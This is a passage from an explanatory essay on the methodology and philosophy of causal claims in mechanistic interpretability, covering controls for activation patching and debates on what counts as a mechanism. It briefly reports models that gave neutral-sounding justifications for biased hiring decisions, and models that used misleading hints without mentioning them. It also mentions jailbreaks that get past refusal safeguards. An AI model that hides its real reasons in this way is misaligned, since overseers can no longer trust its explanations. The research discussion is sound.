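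Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting how complex a map must be to reach a given score. In the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers achieved perfect scores only later in training. This fall in the required complexity suggests that the model itself was doing more of the computation, even if nobody can say how simple a map must be before its score counts.

Testing explanations on new cases doesn't require any view about how networks store information, which is an advantage over the other two restrictions. But it assumes that a variable stays in the same place when the inputs change. If a model handles prices in lira by a separate route, an explanation that is correct for dollars will fail the test. Researchers also have to choose cases that a false explanation would get wrong, and the new sentences with old names show how easily they can choose badly.

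Some rival explanations may make the same predictions for every input. XOR has only four possible inputs, and every explanation on the list is already correct on all four. Explanations that place the same step in different neurons might still predict different results from training the network on a second task, and experimenters could check those predictions by doing the training.

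## Which controls separate evidence from artefact?

A causal result can mislead even if nobody can think of a rival mechanism. It may support a weaker claim than researchers draw from it, or the experimental procedure may have produced the effect.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by Pearl's three levels, using a language model's refusals of harmful requests as their example. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards.

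| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier predicts refusals from a layer's activations | People can decode refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
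| For one successful jailbreak, a certain change to the activations would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked in this case | The change would work on other prompts |

Earlier research cited by Joshi and colleagues shows that being able to decode a property from a model's activations is poor evidence that the model uses it. Simple classifiers can score well even on randomly assigned labels. Another study found no correlation between how accurately a classifier could decode a property and how important that property was to the model's task.

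Claims about single cases look easy to test, since anyone with the weights can rerun a network exactly. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". An experimenter reruns it, replacing layer 5's activations with those from "The Colosseum is in", and the answer changes to "Rome". Joshi and colleagues object that patching activations in this way only makes the change, while a true counterfactual also requires inferring the background conditions of the original run and holding them fixed. But in a network without randomness, those conditions are just the weights and the input, which the experimenter already knows.

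It is less clear what the changed numbers mean. The two prompts' activations may differ in the landmark's name, age and shape as well as its country, and the patch changes all of these together. The result therefore may not show that the model would have answered "Rome" if it had taken the landmark to be in Italy, which is probably what the experimenter wants to conclude. The same problem arose earlier with sentiment and topic. In another of Joshi and colleagues' examples, honest statements are also more formal than dishonest ones, so a feature that separates the two could equally well be labelled "honesty" or "formality". Researchers can check the label with texts in which honesty and formality don't occur together, such as honest slang and formal lies.

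### States the network never reaches

A patch combines parts of two runs, and the result may be a state that no input would produce. Suppose a layer has two units, and its natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first unit's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the units. The paper also reports unnatural states in practice with three common methods, including the search that researchers had used to study Alpaca's price comparisons.

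An unnatural state can be harmless. If the next layer only adds the two units together, changing (1, 0) to (2, −1) makes no difference to it. But an unnatural state can also produce the expected answer by an unexpected route, as in an example that Grant and colleagues constructed. A layer's activation has four numbers, a, b, c and d, which feed three units:

unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2 = b − 0.5

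unit 3 = a + b − c − d

The network sets negative values to zero and adds up the units. It assigns the input to class A if the total is positive and to class B if the total is zero. There are two natural activations for each class. The experimenter calculates the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to a class B activation to see whether the network then classifies it as A.

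| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The patch succeeds, but only by switching on unit 3, which is off for every natural input, so it reveals little about how the network normally recognises class A. Such a patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, a signal from the context normally has to exceed 1 to change the answer to a third class. With unit 3 switched on, 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who never tests a signal between 0.75 and 1 will miss this side effect.

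Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations are from natural ones and repeating the patch in other contexts. Another control moves the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations and checks whether the effect survives. Here that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a total of 0, so the effect disappears. But this control can also reject a good result, because the network never produces the mixture naturally either, and classifies it as B even though it is halfway between the two class A activations.

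Researchers can also discourage unnatural states while they search for an alignment. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange-intervention accuracy. In an artificial task, alignments trained with the penalty worked better on unfamiliar classes, and the distance from natural activations explained 73% of the variation in how well alignments transferred. This is good evidence that the distance is worth measuring. But Grant and colleagues warn that a small distance doesn't rule out that a patch has switched on something new.

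### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a specific way in which distributed alignment search can go wrong. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x

output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3

H1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. H2 could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

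| Swap | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H1 from the source | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H2 from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H3 from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| H1 + H2 from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

For the last swap, the experimenter treats the sum H1 + H2 as a single variable. The sum is 1 for the base and 5 for the source, and the swap shares the difference of 4 equally between the two units. The output changes to 5, as if the experimenter had found where the network carries x. But swapping either unit alone does nothing. The combination works because H1 supplies the variation and H2 supplies the influence. In general, the misleading direction is

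v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

where the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on later layers, and the dormant direction could affect the output but doesn't differ between the inputs.

Makelov and colleagues report two cases in real models. In GPT-2 small, they searched for the position of the repeated name and found a direction in an MLP layer, but that layer contributes almost nothing to the task, according to Wang and colleagues' study of the circuit. In the second case, which concerns editing facts, swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of edit ROME makes. Such an edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't hold the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in so many layers.

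One control is to split the direction into a part that affects the next layer through its weights and a part that does not, then swap along the first part alone. If most of the effect disappears, it depended on variation that normally does not affect the next layer.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject both the control and the word "illusion". They apply the control to H3, which both sides agree carries x, and only 20% of the effect remains. The same calculation for H1 + H2 leaves 40%, so in this network the control favours the wrong direction. Rescaling the used part to unit length doesn't help, because both swaps then have their full effect. This is a serious problem for the toy example, but less clearly one for real models. The toy network has only one output, so its weights use one direction, while a real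 MLP layer has hundreds of outputs.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the network has more than one correct description. Its output equals (H1 + H2) − (H1 − H2) + H3, or x − x + x. Described this way, the network carries three copies of x, two of which normally cancel, and the swap changes one of those two. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent. But their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two parts that communicate a feature would contain such a cancelling pair, and they find it implausible that all these layers represent the feature.

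The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the toy example suggests. Wu and colleagues note that swaps in the MLP layers had an interchange-intervention accuracy of only 0 to 4.2%, compared with about 85% in their own tests of Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues measured how much the swaps shrank the gap between the two names' logits, which can shrink considerably without changing the model's answer. Requiring high accuracy would have ruled out the misleading direction.

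The two sides agree about what the swap does to the toy network. It proves that the direction can control the output, but the claim that the network normally uses this direction to carry x needs more support, because the swap sets H2 to 2 and no input ever does. Measuring how far the swapped activations are from natural ones would reveal this. Makelov and colleagues found another direction, for the name's position in GPT-2, that has better support. It was where earlier work on the circuit suggested it would be, and they confirmed its role with experiments on the parts of the network that interact with it.

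### Structure in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the number of regions they tested. At a 5% significance threshold, testing 1,000 regions with no real effect will produce about 50 false positives.

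*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adapts the dead salmon experiment to a BERT network with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Many did at the 5% level, though the researchers expect these correlations to disappear after a correction for multiple tests. A classifier trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and the correction wouldn't remove that result. This is probably because a random network scrambles the words in a review without erasing them, so the classifier can still detect words such as "awful".

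The control is to run the same analysis on a network with the same design but random weights, and to count only the difference between the two results. For classifiers of this kind, the comparison removed some discoveries and made others much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to find where in the network an effect arises, or use a partly trained version to find when in training it arises. Other methods have the same problem. Studies have found plausible feature-importance maps and apparently meaningful learned features in random networks, and Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps scored perfectly on untrained models.

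The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test. A trained network could represent sentiment far better than a random one and still not use that representation for its task. Comparison with random weights also doesn't resolve cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, which the paper distinguishes from false discoveries.

### Scrambling the labels

Eftekharizadeh developed stricter controls for the experiments mentioned earlier, in which a misleading hint changed models' answers but rarely appeared in their explanations. The three main models received the hint "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. When a model then explains why it chose X, the written explanation can't show whether the computation that produced it used the hint, because a model could use the hint without mentioning it.

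The study tried three methods that researchers often use to support such claims. Each needs its own control.

The simplest approach is to look for a few components that carry most of the hint's effect. In an earlier test with a different hint, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect on one model's answers. This was 2.85 times what random components of the same kind from the same layers recovered, so the method can find a large effect. For explanations, the ratio was only 1.85, below the 2.0 that the study required. The components that stood out may simply have been important for writing any text.

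Another method is to copy activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. This moved the measured output by 0.194, but copying activations from a run with a different hint moved it by 0.189, so the shift is little evidence that the copied activations carried the hint. The shift came largely from a misalignment that put activations from one word onto another. After Eftekharizadeh corrected the misalignment, the difference between the two hints was −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

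The most detailed test used a direction that represents which option the hint names. For each question, the program recorded how the activations changed when the hint named option X′ instead of X, and modelled this change as

change = β(X′) − β(X) + error

where each option has its own β, a list of numbers fitted across many questions. The difference between two βs gives a direction for that pair of options. In all the models tested, the fitted βs explained 94 to 97% of the variation in these changes on new questions, so the activations clearly contained the hint.

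To test whether the explanation used it, the program either erased the part of the activation along the direction or replaced it with its value under the other hint. The effect was measured on the first word of the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the hint. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing had an effect of 0.0028, with an interval from 0.0022 to 0.0035. This is tiny but clearly above zero. Two controls then asked whether a direction without information about the hint would do the same:

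- A random direction with the same statistical spread as the real activations. The hint direction had a clearly larger effect in all three repetitions.
- A direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels. The program replaced the two option letters for each training question with random ones and fitted the βs again. This direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

The result failed because the study required the upper end of the interval for this share to be below 50%. A researcher using only the random direction as a control would probably have accepted it. The scrambled direction probably does so well because it comes from the same real changes in activation, so it captures what happens when a hint changes, whichever options are involved. Scrambling also changed which pairs of options appeared together in the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the hint perfectly.

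A further check compared the sizes of the edits. Erasing along a direction removes however much of the activation lies along it, so two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. Here the comparison was fair, because erasing along the scrambled direction made edits 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as erasing along the hint direction. The study also required each control's own effect to be within 0.1 of zero, but this requirement made little difference because the effects were all far smaller.

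The results for the other two main models didn't meet the rules. Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect, while Qwen3-8B showed an effect of about 0.0001 when the program replaced the activation.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on replacement but not on erasing. Replacing the activation had an effect of 0.00047, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16 to 23% of it. But the edits along the hint direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one. If effects are proportional to edit size, equal edits would have raised the scrambled share to between 40 and 65%, and the model might well have failed. Another possible explanation for the result is that changing the hint to X′ also turned an expert who agreed with the answer into one who disagreed, because the answer being explained was always X. Eftekharizadeh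 reports the pass with both problems and doesn't change the rules to remove it.

Results from the same model show why researchers should fix their tests in advance. Erasing had an effect of 0.0018 on a preliminary set of questions, and the interval excluded zero. On the final set, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures only that use of the hint is "not established". A failed test is strong evidence against a claim only if the test would probably have passed had the claim been true, which is doubtful here. The program edited one direction at one position, in an early layer chosen because the hint was easiest to decode there. The hint remained in the prompt, so the model could have read it again while writing the explanation. The model could also have used a different layer, or several positions at once.

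### What papers leave unstated

Each of these controls tests an assumption, so readers need to know a result's assumptions to ask for the right control. A patching result, for example, may depend on the assumptions that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway and that the output metric captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked how often papers state such assumptions. They selected ten papers, including several discussed above, and one person coded them. None had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a performance measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately explaining why it would support one.

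Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and they report that none had such a section either. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the full texts had one. The coders also agreed on only 57% of papers when they judged whether assumptions were disclosed. The ten-paper audit is better evidence, but it is small, and Lin and Liu didn't choose its papers at random. Requiring a separate section is also a strict standard, since a paper can state its assumptions elsewhere.

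Joshi and colleagues ran a related pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers and found that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, such as those that call a patching result "the circuit". Language models did most of the coding, with only moderate agreement between them. The coding rules also counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a classifier can read the information. Leaving out cases that rest on conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47%. Neither audit shows that the papers' findings are wrong.

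### Checks for a causal claim

- **Wording:** Does the claim go beyond what the experiment changed and measured, or beyond the prompts it covered?
- **Meaning:** Does the variable keep its label on examples that separate it from the properties it usually occurs with?
- **Natural states:** How far are the patched activations from those the network produces by itself, and does the effect hold in other contexts?
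- **Normal use:** Do other parts of the network write to and read from the patched direction during ordinary runs?
- **Random weights:** How much of the result appears when the same analysis runs on an untrained network?
- **Scrambled labels:** How much of the effect remains when the same procedure has no information about the variable and makes edits of the same size?
- **Advance decisions:** Did the researchers choose the layer, metric and pass mark before they saw the final results?
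- **Failure:** If the test failed, would it probably have passed had the claim been true?
- **Assumptions:** Which assumption would overturn the conclusion if it were false, and has anyone tested it?

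## When does a causal explanation count as a mechanism?

People can agree on the results of every experiment on a network and still disagree about whether anyone has found its mechanism, because they mean different things by "mechanism". According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in mechanistic interpretability do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Philosophers of science have debated similar questions for decades, mostly about biology, and several have applied their answers to neural networks.

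### Knowing what would change

Woodward's view, called interventionism, is that we explain an outcome by showing what it depends on, so that we know how it would have differed if something else had been changed. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, quotes Woodward's four conditions for a change I to count as an intervention on X that tests X's effect on Y. In plain terms:

- I causes X.
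- I overrides X's usual causes.
- I affects Y only through X.
- I is statistically independent of anything that affects Y by another route.

The generator that painted grass under the cows broke the third condition, because its edits reached the classifier's output through the grass.

Interventionism fits how people explain things whose parts they don't know. Doctors knew that aspirin lowers a fever long before anyone knew how. On this view, they could already explain why a patient's temperature had fallen, and the chemistry later added further explanations. Interventionism also shows why a falling barometer doesn't explain a storm, because forcing the needle down won't cause one.

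An interventionist explanation can cover a system's internal parts, so it need not be as shallow as a critic may claim. Someone who knows only that the pedal makes a car go faster can't say what will happen if the fuel line is blocked, but interventionists can intervene on the fuel line too. Similarly, they can set an internal unit to zero to distinguish the two loan networks described earlier, whose scores match for every applicant.

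Experiments can also rule out some false parts of a proposed mechanism. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, H3 carries the number x to the output, but swapping in a different value of the sum H1 + H2 also changes the output. An experimenter can test whether x normally acts through H1 and H2 by holding H3 at 1 and changing x from 1 to 5. The output stays at 1, so x does not normally act through them.

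### Parts, activities and organisation

The philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver set a different standard in 2000, which Rabiza summarises in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. On their account, a mechanism consists of entities, which have properties such as location and structure, and activities, which produce change over time. The way these are organised determines how they produce the phenomenon, from its starting conditions to its end. An explanation has to describe all of this, not just list the things that make a difference to the phenomenon.

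The mechanists' best argument is that a description, such as a printout of a network's arithmetic, can be accurate without showing how anything works. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to answer questions about a model's causal organisation by restating what the model does (e.g. "it predicts the next token").

One of their case studies supports this. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks first memorised their training examples and did badly on new ones, then suddenly improved on new ones much later in training. The researchers worked out that the networks had learned to turn each number into a rotation and combine the rotations. They then tracked this procedure through training and found that it had been developing gradually while performance on new examples was still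 poor. Anyone who looked only at the answers would have thought the ability appeared all at once.

An interventionist can accept this result and add that the rotations are more variables on which the output depends, so the two views are closer than they first seem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) mentions critics in the philosophy of neuroscience who want causal explanations without mechanisms, and notes that much of that debate depends on how broadly people define "mechanism".

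Millière and Buckner combine the two views by using interventions to find mechanisms. Since decoding a property from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it, they adopt three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, they must influence behaviour in a task-relevant way, and they must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

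Experiments on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello come close to meeting all three. Researchers could decode the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match, even though the input moves were the same. Millière and Buckner call this tentative evidence and warn that language models may not represent the real world in the same way, because the world is far more complicated than a board game.

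### Finding the parts of a network

Rabiza describes three steps for discovering a mechanism. Decomposition breaks the behaviour into smaller functions or the system into parts, and localisation matches functions to parts. An optional third step, recomposition, combines the results into a working model. In an image classifier, the entities include neurons, filters and layers, and the activities include sliding a filter across the image and setting negative values to zero. The process starts with the weights and an image and ends with a probability for each label.

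*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that researchers need to coordinate such steps, as biologists do, because isolated methods leave them with unconnected facts. Its example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP could classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights important parts of the image would point to the label but wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the network more systematically found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

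Their main case is a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Cammarata, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves and traced their inputs through five early layers, with about 50,000 parameters. They concluded that the network detects simple edges, combines them into lines, and combines lines and early curves into curves. They supported this in several ways:

1. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron, and grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect.
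2. They followed the connections from the curve neurons back to the input.
3. They tested the neurons on natural images, and then on artificial curves with different colours and fills, to rule out that the neurons detected only particular curved objects.
4. They built a curve detector with the same structure, setting its weights by hand, and found that it responded to images in much the same way as the original.

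Kästner and Crook regard the hand-built copy as a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. This seems right for the claim that the described steps are enough to detect curves, but less clearly so for the claim that InceptionV1 uses those steps, because a network with different intermediate steps might also respond like the original. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses them comes mainly from its connections.

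Critics also doubt that this kind of work can scale to large models. Kästner and Crook reply that patterns recur within a network, that researchers can automate some of the work, and that findings about one model may apply to others. They accept that the approach requires a lot of resources and that it is an empirical question how far networks divide into meaningful parts.

### Explanations already in the network

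Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that trained networks already contain explanations of their own behaviour. This is a form of explanatory realism, the view that researchers discover explanations instead of constructing them. They reason that a network that can handle inputs it has never seen must have learned some of the regularities in its training data, and so must contain a structure that produces its answers. They call the ideal account of that structure the "ur-explanation".

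They can then define a strict kind of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. For example, the explanation "one unit holds ten times the number of enquiries, and the output layer adds 10" is behaviourally faithful to both loan networks but explanatorily faithful only to the first.

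They also require an explanation in mechanistic interpretability to meet four conditions. It must concern the neural network itself, not a larger system that also uses tools or other models. It must refer to real entities instead of convenient fictions, describe a continuous causal chain, and be falsifiable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the ur-explanation is unique. A network without randomness does perform one particular calculation on each input, but an explanation has to compress that calculation, and there may be several good ways to do so. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found thousands of explanations that passed its tests on tiny networks, and questions whether an explanation needs to be unique.

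Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on what its users already understand and what they want to do with it. Both claims can be true if explanations relate to a network as maps relate to a landscape. There is only one landscape, but a walker and a geologist need different maps of it. If so, the fact that there is only one network is no reason to call one explanation *the* mechanism.

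Even a unique explanation might be no use to people, because the network could rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which humans can't grasp even with help. They conjecture that humans can understand all, or at least most, of what is important about such networks, but they offer no argument for this and invite others to prove or refute it.

### Can a mathematical object have causes?

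Buijsman rejects an assumption behind all these views, that a model can have causes and effects. People define and analyse a machine learning model as a mathematical function, and nothing causes 2 + 2 to equal 4. A model is also a piece of software, which Buijsman treats as an abstract set of instructions. Thousands of computers can run the same model, so it can't be identical to the physical process in any one of them.

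Buijsman still thinks we can explain a model's output by saying how it depends on the input, the weights or the training data. The changes researchers make can meet all of Woodward's conditions once we replace "cause" in them with a more general kind of dependence.

But mathematical dependence often runs both ways. The lender in the earlier example refused Ana, and the nearest input it would have approved had savings of 26.7. If her savings had been 26.7, the lender would have approved her. Given the chosen distance measure, it seems equally true that if the lender had approved her, the savings on her form would have been 26.7. Yet the decision doesn't explain her savings. Buijsman's solution is to take the explanation's direction from the order of computation, since any computer running the model has to read the savings before it calculates the score.

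We can instead explain the running program, which has causes in the ordinary sense, because electrical charges in a chip affect other charges and overwriting an activation is a physical act. The program can also go wrong in ways that the abstract model can't. If a faulty memory chip changes a number, the fault explains that run's output, but we learn nothing from it about the model. Buijsman notes that, without such malfunctions, we get the same answers whether we explain the program or the model. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the results of patching experiments, since researchers perform them on running programs.

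Neurons in a machine learning model are a problem for anyone who insists that a mechanism must have real parts. Rabiza assumes that these neurons are mathematical abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware. But a computer can use the same memory for one neuron's value and then for another's, so a neuron need not correspond to any lasting physical object. A mechanist can reply that parts are defined by what they do in the process, but parts defined this way are less like the parts of a clock or a cell.

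Some explanations of models clearly aren't causal. Buijsman gives the example of a theorem that three common statistical definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, except in special cases such as when the groups have equal underlying rates. The theorem explains why an engineer keeps failing to satisfy all three, and no experiment on the network's parts would explain it better.

### One behaviour, many arrangements

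Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if different physical arrangements can produce it. They developed the idea in debates about the mind, where it seemed possible that creatures with very different brains could all feel pain. If many arrangements of a neural network can likewise produce the same behaviour, a mechanism may be the wrong thing to look for, because finding one may reveal little about another model, or about the same model after more training.

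Kästner and Crook respond with Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's "contravariance principle". According to this principle, a hard task has fewer good solutions than an easy one, so systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should come to work in similar ways. This is a theoretical reason for optimism, but researchers still have to check how similar any two models are.

A single network can also produce the same behaviour in more than one way. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copied the right name in GPT-2 small, other heads copied it instead. A network like this can still have a mechanism, just as an aircraft with a backup hydraulic system has a mechanism for moving its rudder. A description that omits the backup is only incomplete. But the more backups there are, the less useful it is to list them, and the stronger the case for describing what they have in common.

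Williams and colleagues think that researchers can describe a system at different levels of detail without giving up on mechanisms. A biologist may treat a neuron's firing as a single step, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and neither is more real than the other.

### Faithful explanations or good reasons?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use understandable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She was criticizing surrogates, which are simple models that imitate complicated ones. A surrogate will presumably differ from the original somewhere. If it never did, people could use the surrogate instead. If a surrogate agrees with a lender's model on 95 of 100 applicants, it misdescribes the other five decisions, and the lender's model may have produced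 even the 95 matching answers in a different way.

Kästner and Crook quote Rudin's complaint that such methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing", but they would investigate the model more thoroughly rather than replace it, as Rudin would. Her argument applies most directly to causal proxies and the replacement models behind attribution graphs. It applies less directly to an experiment on the original network, though the researcher's simplified account of the result may still leave something out.

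*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) questions whether people need that much fidelity. When a council bans tall buildings, residents ask for its reasons, such as protecting parks, not for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that if machines take over decisions from people, the same kind of explanation should usually be enough to judge whether a decision was justified. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win.

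Zerilli thinks a good explanation of this kind has to be short enough to understand and accurate enough to predict what the system will do. He describes a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" leaves out layers and weights, but it is enough to show that the decision was unjustified.

This is a good answer for someone who wants to contest a decision, as long as the stated reason affected the decision. Zerilli discusses a tool that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. He says an explanation that cited race would be misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. This concedes too much, because a lawyer who relied on that explanation might accuse the developer of using race as an input, and the developer could easily show that this was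 false.

Zerilli also assumes that these systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. He was writing about systems trained to predict labels, and the assumption is much less safe for language models that explain themselves. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, for example, the models gave neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions. Zerilli accepts that repairing a malfunction may require a deeper explanation. Judging a decision that rests on a correlation nobody can make sense of may require one too.

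### Where the positions differ

Much of the dispute disappears once we ask what each explanation is for. Three disagreements remain.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think each network has one ideal explanation, while Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. If two accounts predict and control a network equally well, Williams and colleagues can accept both, but a realist can do so only if they describe the same structure.

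**Natural parts.** Few people in this debate insist that a part must be a neuron. Kästner and Crook accept circuits and patterns spread across many neurons, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network's features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to infer. People disagree about whether such parts must belong to the network's own organisation. Williams and colleagues would judge a division into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how closely it matches the network's "real" structure.

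**Purpose.** Nearly everyone accepts that an explanation's purpose determines how much detail it needs, but that doesn't mean the purpose determines whether the explanation is true. Whether snow changed the classifier's answer, for example, doesn't depend on why someone wants to know. Some purposes also require evidence from outside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes principles for turning separate findings into knowledge of mechanisms, but says that only evidence from outside interpretability can establish what those mechanisms reveal about the world. The curve circuit might suggest how animals see curves, for example, but testing that would require studying animals.

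The table applies the main positions to the claim that InceptionV1 detects curves by combining edges into lines and lines into curves.

| Position | What would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Interventionism | Changing the line detectors changes the curve neurons' responses as predicted, and by no other route |
| Mechanism | The same result, with an account of the parts, what they do and how they are organised from pixels to curves |
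| Ayonrinde and Jaburi's realism | The steps in the explanation match the network's activations at every layer |
| Buijsman's mathematical view | The curve neurons' values depend on the line detectors' values in the stated way, whether or not we call this causation |
| Rudin's objection | Only exact agreement would make the account fully faithful, and then the hand-built copy could replace the original |
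| Zerilli's explanation by reasons | To judge a decision, it is usually enough to know that a curve in the image affected it |

One experiment would be relevant to most of these positions. Researchers could silence the detectors for lines at one angle in the original network and check whether the curve neurons that depend on them respond less while other curve neurons respond as before. They could then make the same change in the hand-built copy and compare the results. A rival account with different intermediate steps might match the network's responses to every ordinary image, but it would be much less likely to predict the effects of this change.
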